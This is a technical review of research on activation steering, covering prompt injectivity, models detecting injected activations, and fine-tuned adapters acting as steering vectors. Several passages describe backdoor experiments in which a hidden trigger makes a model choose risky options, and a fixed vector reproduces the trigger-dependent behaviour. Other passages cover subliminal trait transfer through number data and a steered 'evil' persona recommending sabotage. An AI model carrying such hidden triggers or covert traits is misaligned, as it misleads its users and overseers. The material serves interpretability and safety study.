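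The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that the map from a prompt to its last token's hidden state is almost surely injective in a standard transformer. "Injective" means that different prompts always give different hidden states, and "almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero if the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution.

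The squared distance between the states of two different prompts is a function of the model's weights. Because a transformer consists of smooth operations, this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states, so the states differ for all weights outside a set with no volume. They also show that a finite number of training steps preserves this property.

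They then compared every pair of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same state in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last.

If every state comes from only one prompt, the prompt should be recoverable from its states. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, recovers it one token at a time. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries vocabulary tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It keeps that token and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

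The proof assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found a few collisions after rounding activations to 4 bits, but none at 8 bits. Some collisions must exist even at normal precision. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, while one token carries about 17 bits. So there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states for the last token, and some of those prompts must share a state, though this argument doesn't show how to find them.

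### From injectivity to steering

A model with a limited context accepts a finite number of prompts, so their states are isolated points in a continuous space. Suppose one text gives the state r at the steering layer and another gives r′. Steering moves the first state onto the second only if

αv = r′ − r

There are finitely many such differences, so a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution equals one of them with probability zero.

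A difference-of-means steering vector is the difference between the average states of two sets of actual prompts, so it might be more likely than a random vector to produce a state that some prompt also produces. If each set contains only one prompt, with states r and r′, a match is guaranteed, because adding r′ − r to r gives r′. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts in each set. The vector is then a real-analytic function of the weights, so they can reuse the earlier argument that if the steered and natural states differ for one choice of weights, they differ for almost all choices.

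This proof also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that the prompts in a set never all have the same token at the same position. Chat prompts violate the second assumption because chat templates begin and end every prompt with the same tokens. The proof seems repairable, since the main step that uses this assumption fails only if all the prompts with the trait end in one token and all the prompts without it end in another.

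Someone could also build a steering vector that matches a prompted state at one token. Mishra and colleagues prove that, with the same vector, the states will almost surely differ at the next token, because matching there requires a different shift. For example, suppose matching a prompt requires a shift of (3, 1) at one token and (2, 4) at the next. Adding (3, 1) at both tokens matches the first state exactly and leaves the second about 3.2 units away.

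These theorems apply to fixed vectors. An edit that changes from token to token can match a prompt exactly, as Heyman and Vandeputte's Δᵢ does by definition.

### Searching for a prompt behind a steered state

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to about 1 billion parameters. In their persona experiments, they gave each model ten questions and added a vector for an "evil" character at the middle layer. When asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, the Llama model recommended clear goals and a strong network without steering, but sabotage with it.

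SipIt recovered the original questions from the unsteered states. On the steered states it failed at the first token for every model and every question, because no token in the vocabulary produced a state close to the steered one. Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position. This usually reconstructed the original question, which the model answered as it normally would. In Llama, increasing the steering coefficient didn't make the steered states resemble those of other tokens.

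The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it sounds. No text precedes that token, so prompts can produce only one state there for each vocabulary entry. A prompt that asks for a persona affects the tokens after the request and makes the input longer. SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so it could not have found a match that used such a prompt.

The reconstruction of the original question also has a simple geometric explanation. Let D be the distance between the states that the original token and another candidate produce, and let c be the cosine similarity between that difference and v. When c is positive, the other candidate becomes the nearer one only if

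α‖v‖ > D / (2c)

Most differences between tokens have little to do with an evil persona, so c is probably small. With D = 10 and c = 0.1, the added vector must be longer than 50. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a related result, that SipIt can still return the original prompt if a shift is shorter than half the smallest gap between candidates. The reconstructions therefore suggest that swapping single tokens doesn't imitate steering, but they provide little evidence about longer rewrites.

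### When examples increase the distance

Mishra and colleagues reached similar conclusions with vectors that affect refusals, and used those vectors to test whether worked examples move a model towards its steered states. They placed 1 to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before a question, then compared the model's unsteered states on the question and answer with its steered states on the same tokens without the examples.

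Llama began to behave more like the steered model with 32 to 64 examples in the prompt, but its states were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance increased only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering produce similar behavior in different ways.

Raw L2 distance is a weak test of this conclusion. Without examples, the two runs process the same text, so their states at the steering layer differ only by the added vector αv, and the distance between them is its length. If the examples shift a state by Δ, the distance becomes ‖Δ − αv‖. For instance, if αv has length 4 and the examples move the state 4 units in the same direction and 6 units at right angles to it, the distance rises from 4 to 6, even though the examples have reproduced the entire steering shift.

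Adding 64 examples on any subject would change the states in many ways. A better measure would look only along the steering direction:

share of the steering shift = Δ·v / (α‖v‖²)

In the example above the share is 1, and it would be 0 if the examples caused no movement along v. An experimenter should compare the measured share with the share from the same number of unrelated examples.

Prompts can move states along steering directions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had Claude models write a given sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The states on the sentence's tokens had a higher cosine similarity with the vector for that word than with vectors for other words. The effect varied across tokens, and in Claude Opus 4.1 it disappeared by the final layer.

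Movement along v doesn't show that later layers use v. To test this, an experimenter could remove the part of Δ that lies along v from the prompted run and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. An experimenter could also judge a steered state by its outputs, as Wurgaft and colleagues did by checking whether steering led to outputs that the unsteered model also produces.

### Exact and approximate matches

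The theorems hold for a steering vector of any length above zero. If someone adds a vector a billionth as long as the state, the result is almost surely unreachable by any prompt, yet the model behaves as before. Rounding errors are a similar case. Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on batches of inputs, which slightly changes the activations, so they had to accept near matches even for unsteered states. (They confirmed exact matches by running inputs one at a time.)

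How close prompts can come to steered states is left for future work. Llama's vocabulary allows about 10^5,107 prompts of 1,000 tokens. If their states were spread evenly through a ball in 4,096 dimensions, every point in the ball would have a prompt's state within about an eighteenth of the ball's radius. Real states are not spread evenly, so counting prompts can't settle the question, and someone has to measure the distances.

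Practical steering often seems to move activations far from natural states. In the experiments of *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the steering vector often had to be at least as long as the activation. To correct for this, the paper proposes a diffusion model, trained on natural activations, that moves a steered state back towards them and is meant to preserve its meaning. The length of the vectors is better evidence than the theorems that steered states are unusual, although some departures from natural states are harmless.

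Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for prompts that approximately reproduce steered states. The method adds a suffix to a prompt and repeatedly swaps the suffix's tokens. It keeps swaps that reduce the squared distance, at four layers, between the states just after the suffix and their steered values. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the suffixes reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models.

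German is an easy case because a plain instruction would also work, and nearly identical behaviour doesn't show how close the states were. Still, the result is evidence against a broader claim by Mishra and colleagues that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". Their theorems are about internal states, and a prompt can produce the same behaviour through a different state.

The same distinction limits their advice on safety. They rightly warn that successfully steering a model doesn't show that a prompt could have the same effect, because the behaviour might depend on a state far from any that a prompt produces. But the theorems don't show that prompts can't produce the behaviour.

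### The dispute over belief updating

Mishra and colleagues also challenge *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which treats in-context examples and steering as two ways to change the same belief. They call this a useful abstraction but argue that the two methods are not equivalent inside the model.

No set of examples exactly reproduces the states from a fixed vector. But the belief account requires only equal log-odds, which different states can share. Different states also aren't enough to prove different mechanisms. Injectivity means that even two paraphrases of a question almost surely have different states, and that doesn't imply that each paraphrase has its own mechanism.

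The belief account predicts average behaviour well under moderate steering, but the evidence for it comes mainly from answer probabilities. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to locate the part of the state that determines the log-odds and test whether examples and steering both act through it. Neither side has done this yet.

### Can a model detect an injected vector?

If a model can tell a steered state from a prompted one, the difference between them is large enough for its later layers to use. In the main experiment of a study first posted in October 2025, Lindsey told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. The injected vector for each word was the activation on a request to talk about that word, minus the average activation for other words.

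At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. It reported the injection before it had written the word, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own text. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and it typically didn't report weak injections. Random vectors had to be longer to have any effect, and even then they led to reports in only 9 of 100 trials. Detection therefore depends on the vector's length and direction, whereas the theorems treat all these vectors alike.

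A model can also mistake an injected state for a natural one. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it did so less often when Lindsey had injected the word's vector into the tokens before the reply. Injecting the vector after the reply had no similar effect.

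These trials compare an injection with no injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a comparison with prompting in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In some trials they injected a concept, and in others they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often distinguish injections from ordinary trials, but they also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections. When given "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

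Singh and colleagues infer that the models may be responding to anything unusual. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly found that large open models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept, and tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that an injection can also bias a model toward answering "yes" to a detection question. Lindsey checked for this in Opus 4.1 with unrelated yes-or-no questions and found no increase in "yes" answers.

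A model's internal states can differ even when it doesn't report a difference. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied injections in its answers. The logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the residual stream, but these signs faded in the final layers. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

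Models can also learn to report injections. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that correctly named an injected concept it had not encountered in training. So injected states contain signs of the injection that a model can use, but a prompt about the same concept might leave similar signs.

A sharper test would train a model, or a simple classifier, to distinguish injections from prompts about the same concept, and then test it on new concepts. Singh and colleagues expect that models could learn this distinction. If the classifier succeeded at large steering coefficients and failed at small ones, the coefficient where it began to fail would be a rough upper limit on how strongly a model can be steered while its internal state still resembles one produced by a prompt.

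## Fine-tuned adapters that act as steering vectors

Some fine-tuned models behave almost as if someone had added a steering vector to the original model. The structure of LoRA makes this possible. If b₁, b₂, … are the columns of B and a₁, a₂, … are the rows of A, an adapter of rank r adds

BAh = b₁(a₁·h) + b₂(a₂·h) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·h)

to the output of a weight matrix with input h. Each bᵢ is a fixed direction, and aᵢ·h is the amount of it that the current token receives. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, describe this as conditional steering.

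If the amount of each direction that an adapter adds barely varies across tokens, the adapter acts as a constant steering vector. Suppose a rank-2 adapter has directions b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). If it adds (5.0, 0.1) at one token and (5.2, −0.1) at the next, adding a constant (5.1, 0) would have almost the same effect. If it adds (5, 0) and then (0, 5), the best constant is (2.5, 2.5), which differs from each by about 3.5 units. An adapter can also keep one direction but vary the amount. Every rank-1 adapter does this, so parallel outputs are informative only at higher ranks.

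Above rank 1, the individual pairs of aᵢ and bᵢ have no fixed meaning, because for any invertible matrix M, BM⁻¹ and MA have the same product as B and A but contain different directions. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes an adapter that uses only the k largest positive amounts at each token, which removes most of this freedom to choose directions. With ordinary LoRA, studying the whole sum is safer than studying individual pairs.

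### Facts and traits that the training data only imply

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, did this for a surprising kind of generalisation. In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model states or uses something that its training data only imply. They trained Gemma 3 12B on four such tasks:

| Task | Training data | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
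| Risky or safe behaviour | Choices that always favour the risky option, or always the safe one, without labels | Does the model describe itself as risky or safe? |
| Risk backdoor | Risky choices if the prompt contains a trigger, safe choices otherwise | Does the model report that it has a backdoor? |
| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities | Can the model name the city and answer questions about it? |
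| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a Python function with a random name | Can the model describe the function? |

The adapters had rank 64 and changed only MLP blocks, either at every layer or at a single layer. The best single-layer adapter did at least as well as the all-layer one, except on the backdoor task, where every method did poorly. On Locations and Functions, the all-layer adapter showed almost no out-of-context reasoning, probably because it overfitted. The evidence for a steering vector therefore comes from single-layer adapters, which are less common in practice.

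Wang and colleagues recorded what the single-layer adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then compared all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors. On every task except the backdoor, which they left out of this analysis, the cosine similarities almost always had an absolute value close to 1. A rank-64 adapter could have used many directions, so this similarity is a result of training. But cosine similarity ignores length, and taking absolute values makes opposite vectors count as parallel. The measurement therefore shows that the adapter used one direction on these two texts, but not whether it added a constant amount.

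To test that, they extracted a vector from the adapter by averaging its directions, scaled it to a fixed length, and added it to the original model. On Functions, the extracted vectors came close to the adapter at early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well, so the differences between directions that averaging removes seem to matter somewhat.

Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating the adapters on every task except the backdoor. However, Wang and colleagues added them only at the last token before the answer for the risk tasks, and only at the codename's tokens for Locations and Functions. An adapter processes every token, so it has to learn where to act.

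The trained vectors also had very low cosine similarity with the ones a researcher would have guessed. For a codenamed city, the obvious guess is the average activation on "London" minus the activation on "City 12345", which also works well at early layers. Training with different random seeds gave vectors that had low similarity with one another. The vectors produced similar answers from different states at the layer where they acted. This doesn't happen on every task. When Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors for maths that were orthogonal to the original ones, at two middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, neither performed as well as the original.

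Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the concept and uses it in many tasks, and that both LoRA and vector training push the activations towards that representation. The low similarities count against a simple version of this idea, in which each concept has a single direction. But later layers might turn different directions into the same concept.

### A fixed vector with a conditional effect

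With a trained, fixed vector always added at the last token, the model performed the backdoor task almost perfectly on new examples in the training format. This is surprising because the model must behave differently when the trigger is present, which seems to require a change that depends on the input.

Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. If the prompt contains the trigger, the last token attends to it and picks up information that favours the risky option. Without the trigger, there is no matching key. This explanation is supported by the finding that the trigger stopped working when they restored the original model's queries for the last token at all layers. So a change in behaviour that depends on the input could still come from a constant intervention.

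With either the adapter or the vector, the model scored lower than the original model at reporting the backdoor. Because the adapter failed, the task can't show whether a vector is enough for out-of-context reasoning in cases where an adapter succeeds.

### Models that describe their own training

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this work to other behaviours. They trained models to make risky choices, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model tries to make a user say "ring" or "spring". They then asked the models about themselves, for example whether they wrote secure code. The scores are the share of answers that showed awareness of the trained behaviour:

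| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

For a rank-1 adapter, adding a constant amount was nearly enough. The larger adapter still did better on the word game, the most complicated of the behaviours.

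The vectors for risky choices and insecure code had cosine similarities near zero, and Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the model represents self-awareness separately in each domain. Low similarity is weak evidence for this, because Wang and colleagues found it even between vectors for the same task. A transfer test gives stronger evidence, since vectors for one domain scored only 0.10 to 0.22 in the other.

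### Reading the subject of training from unrelated text

If narrow fine-tuning adds something close to a constant vector, that vector should be present even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the oracle shift, which is the fine-tuned model's hidden state minus the original model's on the same input. They averaged this shift at the middle layer over 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on such things as false facts about baking, bad medical advice, or a game about a hidden word.

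They interpreted the average shift in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model output related words. For a model trained to love cats, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations. When they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 prompts.

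The shift also affected predictions. In three models, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along the average shift with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the training documents became worse, while those on ordinary web text improved in two of the three models. Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. Every training document has the same subject, so the model can reduce its training error by always leaning towards that subject.

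Results from mixing unrelated text into the training data support this explanation. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agents largely failed. However, some models then learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

Averaging the oracle shift over thousands of texts cancels whatever differs between them, so the average can be clear even if the constant part of the shift is small compared with the part that varies.

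### From a prompt to a fine-tuned model

Experiments on subliminal learning directly connect prompting, steering and fine-tuning. A "teacher" model with a system prompt such as "You love cats." writes sequences of numbers. A "student", initially the same model without the prompt, is fine-tuned on the numbers and develops a preference for cats.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared two vectors in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The teacher vector is the average change in hidden states when the trait prompt replaces a neutral one, and the student vector is the average oracle shift after training with rank-8 LoRA. The two became closely aligned during training. The vectors of students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the teacher vectors.

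Interventions on the vectors changed the trait as well:

- Steering a teacher with its vector, without the trait prompt, still produced numbers that passed on the trait.
- Removing the teacher vector while a prompted teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.
- Resetting the student's activations along the student vector to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait.

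This is good evidence that a prompt and a fine-tune can move a model in the same direction on average. It isn't evidence that the resulting states fully match, because the comparison averages over inputs and ignores how far each one moves the model, and because part of the trait remained after the reset.

The steering results also predicted which traits would transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the steering effect correlated with the student's later preference at 0.75, and preferences for the four animals that steering couldn't promote didn't transfer at all. The peacock was an exception. Its vector steered the model well, but the student needed ten passes through the data to learn the preference, instead of the two used for the other animals.

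With full fine-tuning, students picked up steering vectors less consistently, and subliminal learning didn't occur. So a low-rank adapter may be especially likely to learn a constant shift, and results from LoRA may not apply to fully fine-tuned models.

### Constant vectors, LoRA and full reinforcement learning

A more demanding test is whether constant vectors can match fine-tuning on a skill. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning on maths problems, and trained rank-4 LoRA adapters and full models in the same way. The table shows accuracy in percent, with training and test problems from the same dataset:

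| Dataset and model | Original | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
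| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The near-zero scores make the benefit of training look larger than it was. An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, so some of the gain probably comes from learning the format. The Math model is a better comparison, and on it the vectors recovered about 88% of the gain from full fine-tuning on both datasets, while LoRA recovered 97% to 98%. LoRA beat the vectors in six of the eight rows, usually by a few points, which suggests that adjusting the shift to each input helps a little.

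*Label-free steering* compares steering vectors with full fine-tuning when both are trained without correct answers, using a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. On 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.7% with vectors and 77.0% with full fine-tuning. When the reward used the correct answers, the vectors reached 75.5% and full fine-tuning 87.9%. The two methods therefore scored about the same without labels partly because the weaker reward limited full fine-tuning but not the vectors.

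The 12-point gap with labels is also hard to interpret, because the models were tested on the same 500 problems they were trained on. Full fine-tuning may have memorised some answers, which a few constant vectors can hardly do. On 4,500 problems outside the training set, the vectors trained without labels still raised accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9%.

An adapter with the same number of parameters as the vectors reached only 69.3% without labels. But it changed attention queries in 14 layers, while the vectors changed the MLP output in all 28, so the difference may come from where each method acts.

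Image generators provide a cleaner comparison. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) fitted constant vectors to six image models so that each model's outputs would imitate those of a version improved by reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the improvement, and a LoRA adapter of the same size, fitted in the same way, had no detectable advantage.

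Averaging the activation differences recovered much less, between 12% and 79%. For a model trained to draw legible text, the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to this average kept 96% of their benefit. So the average difference can be a poor steering vector even when a good constant one exists.

### When to expect a constant vector

Constant vectors seem to work best when the original model already represents what the training teaches. Blank and colleagues' results with animals fit this pattern, as do the results with image models. When fine-tuning taught an image model to draw a fictional person it had never seen, constant vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA adapter of the same size did better.

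Narrow training data also help an adapter act as a steering vector, as Minder and colleagues' mixing experiments show, and so does having a single concept to learn. A model trained on both risky choices and insecure code would probably need at least two directions, since the vectors for one had so little effect on the other. Mathematical reasoning fits the single-concept condition only loosely, unless "reason step by step" counts as one concept.

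In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained an adapter for reasoning that looks much less like a constant vector. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model, with a rank-1 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix. The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. How much each part of the adapter added varied from token to token. One part was consistently active around the word "Wait", and another at single-letter variables in formulas. Steering with the adapter's directions gave inconclusive results, and had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation size.

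The training objective can also make the amounts depend more on the input. Huang and colleagues trained adapters to classify each token of a summary as faithful or invented, then used those adapters to generate summaries. The projections aᵢ·h separated faithful from invented tokens with an average score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With ordinary fine-tuning on summaries, the score was 0.63.

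The variation in each aᵢ·h may not affect behaviour, however. To test this, an experimenter could replace each aᵢ·h with its average over many texts and run the model again. If most of the trained behaviour disappeared, the adapter would not be acting as a constant vector, even if its outputs were parallel. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derive constant vectors from adapters by a related kind of averaging, and their error bound grows with how much an adapter's effect varies between inputs.

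The image results suggest that the average may be the wrong constant, so the experimenter should also fit the best constant vector and compare it with a LoRA adapter of the same size at the same layer, on new inputs. If the adapter clearly and repeatedly did better on a narrow, familiar concept, that would be strong evidence against the steering-vector account.

Both tests concern behaviour. To compare internal states, the experimenter could take a constant shift from the original model's states to the fine-tuned model's and calculate its R² on new texts, as in the comparison of two prompts. An R² near 1 at the adapted layer would mean that steering nearly reproduces the fine-tuned states there, and a low R² would rule out a close match.

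## When an activation edit can reproduce a weight update

A constant vector can't copy the part of fine-tuning's effect that changes with the input, but an activation edit can be any function of the hidden state it changes. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Dyah Adila, John Cooper and colleagues work out which weight changes such an edit can imitate and where in a layer it should act. They describe the two kinds of change as equivalent to first order, meaning their effects can match when both changes are small enough to ignore squared terms.

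### Matching the terms

Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use a gated MLP, which has three weight matrices:

y = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

Here h is the MLP's input, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Let g = W_g h, u = W_u h and m = φ(g) ⊙ u, so that y = W_d m.

If someone adds a small vector δ to h, then g changes by W_g δ and u changes by W_u δ. If they fine-tune the matrices instead, g changes by (ΔW_g)h, u changes by (ΔW_u)h, and W_d itself changes by ΔW_d. The product rule then gives the first-order change in y, which has up to three terms:

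| Source of the change | Fine-tuning | Adding δ before the MLP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| g | W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ (ΔW_g)h] | W_d[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ W_g δ] |
| u | W_d[φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u)h] | W_d[φ(g) ⊙ W_u δ] |
| W_d | (ΔW_d)m | None |

The first two rows match if W_g δ = (ΔW_g)h and W_u δ = (ΔW_u)h. The last row has no counterpart, because an edit before the MLP does not change W_d. Suppose an MLP has a single neuron with m = 12 and W_d = (1, 0), so it outputs (12, 0). Changing W_d to (1, 0.1) gives (12, 1.2). An edit before the MLP can change m, but the second output coordinate stays at zero.

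In their November 2025 blog post *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, Adila and Cooper conclude that matching the full update with an edit before the MLP is very hard and may be impossible. The one-neuron example overstates this obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP and only 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, so W_d can probably produce a change in any direction. To first order, the edit's total effect is a square matrix times δ. If that matrix is invertible, some δ produces the whole fine-tuning change at a given token. But the matrix depends on g and u, so the required δ is a complicated function of h, and it may be too large for the first-order formula to hold.

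### Where in the block to edit

Adding δ to the MLP's output y avoids this problem. Setting δ = y_FT − y, where y_FT is the fine-tuned MLP's output, supplies all three terms exactly.

The MLP's output is only part of what a layer, or transformer block, passes on, however. Leaving out normalisation,

block output = x + MLP(x), where x = block input + attention output

The first x bypasses the MLP and reaches the output through a skip connection. Fine-tuning usually changes x as well, through the attention weights and the earlier layers. Adila and Cooper estimate that an edit to the MLP's output covers at most about 70% of the block output that fine-tuning changes, and only about 40% in some layers.

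Adila and colleagues therefore recommend editing after the skip connection. Adding the same δ just before or just after the skip connection gives the same sum, but a trained edit computes δ from the state at the point where it acts. After the MLP, that state is MLP(x) alone. After the skip connection, it is x + MLP(x), which includes the attention output. In the extreme case where W_d is zero, the MLP outputs zero for every input, so an edit computed from that output alone adds the same vector each time, while an edit after the skip connection can still vary with x.

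The later position has a drawback too, because a linear edit there has access only to the sum of the skip connection and the MLP output. A value of 5 in some direction might be 2 from the skip connection and 3 from the MLP, or 4 and 1. To double the MLP's contribution, the edit should add 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, but its input in that direction is 5 both times. Adila and colleagues prove that a linear edit after the skip connection can exactly reproduce one after the MLP if the two contributions occupy separate directions. Otherwise, the error depends on how much the contributions overlap.

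### Copying the fine-tuned state

The oracle shift is the difference between the fine-tuned and original hidden states, h_FT − h_base, so adding it to the original state always gives the fine-tuned state. This match is as trivial as the one between a prompt and an edit that can differ at every token. The useful question is how simple a function of the hidden state can be and still approximate the oracle shift.

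Even the oracle shift may not reproduce the fine-tuned output when added at a single layer, because the later layers keep their original weights. In a follow-up post, *pre MLP steering*, Adila added the shift to the attention output of one layer at a time while models answered two-choice questions from Winogrande, a commonsense benchmark. In Llama, this moved the output probabilities towards the fine-tuned model's at many layers, especially the middle ones. In Gemma, it had almost no effect at any layer after the first. Adding the shift after the MLP instead did affect Gemma's output in the middle layers, particularly at the answer tokens.

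Adila infers that something inside Gemma's MLP blocks the shift. The first possible cause considered was φ, which differs between the two models, but the factors φ′(g) ⊙ u and φ(g) that scale an edit have similar sizes in both. The cause is still unknown. In a standard block, the attention output also travels along the skip connection, so a bottleneck in the MLP shouldn't stop the shift completely.

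Adila and Cooper's earlier post found that the oracle shifts lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. That doesn't mean a linear function of h can predict them. Suppose one coordinate of h is −1, 0 and 1 in three states, and fine-tuning moves those states by 1, 0 and 1 units in the same direction. All the shifts lie along one line, but the best linear function with a constant term predicts 2/3 for every state.

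When Adila and Cooper replaced the oracle shift with its best linear approximation, the edited model no longer closely matched the fine-tuned one. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities. With the linear approximation, the divergence was about as high as with ReFT, a method that isn't designed to copy fine-tuned states, and it was often slightly higher.

### Training the edit instead

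*ReFT* (2024) introduced representation fine-tuning, which freezes the model's weights and trains a low-rank edit to its hidden states. The main version is

edited h = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R has a few rows, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The edit replaces the coordinates Rh with Wh + b. If h = (2, 5, 7), R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 1, 0) and b = 1, the edit replaces the first coordinate with 5 + 1, giving (6, 5, 7). A steering vector could only add the same amount to that coordinate for every h.

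On eight commonsense benchmarks, Llama-3-8B averaged 86.6% with ReFT and 80.8% with LoRA, although LoRA trained 27 times as many parameters. ReFT did worse on four sets of arithmetic problems, where the older LLaMA-7B scored 42.6% with ReFT and 46.9% with LoRA. ReFT edits activations at only the first and last few tokens of the prompt. According to *ReFT*, the edit's effect weakens as the answer gets longer, which may explain the arithmetic results.

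Adila and colleagues trained a simpler edit at the output of every block:

edited h = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

They also tried a linear version, without φ. At rank 8, Llama-3.2-1B needs 524,288 trained numbers for this edit across its 16 layers, about 0.04% of the model's parameters. LoRA used about 0.45%. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, over six benchmarks of reading, commonsense, science, maths and nested list operations:

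| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Linear edit after each block | One vector after each block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

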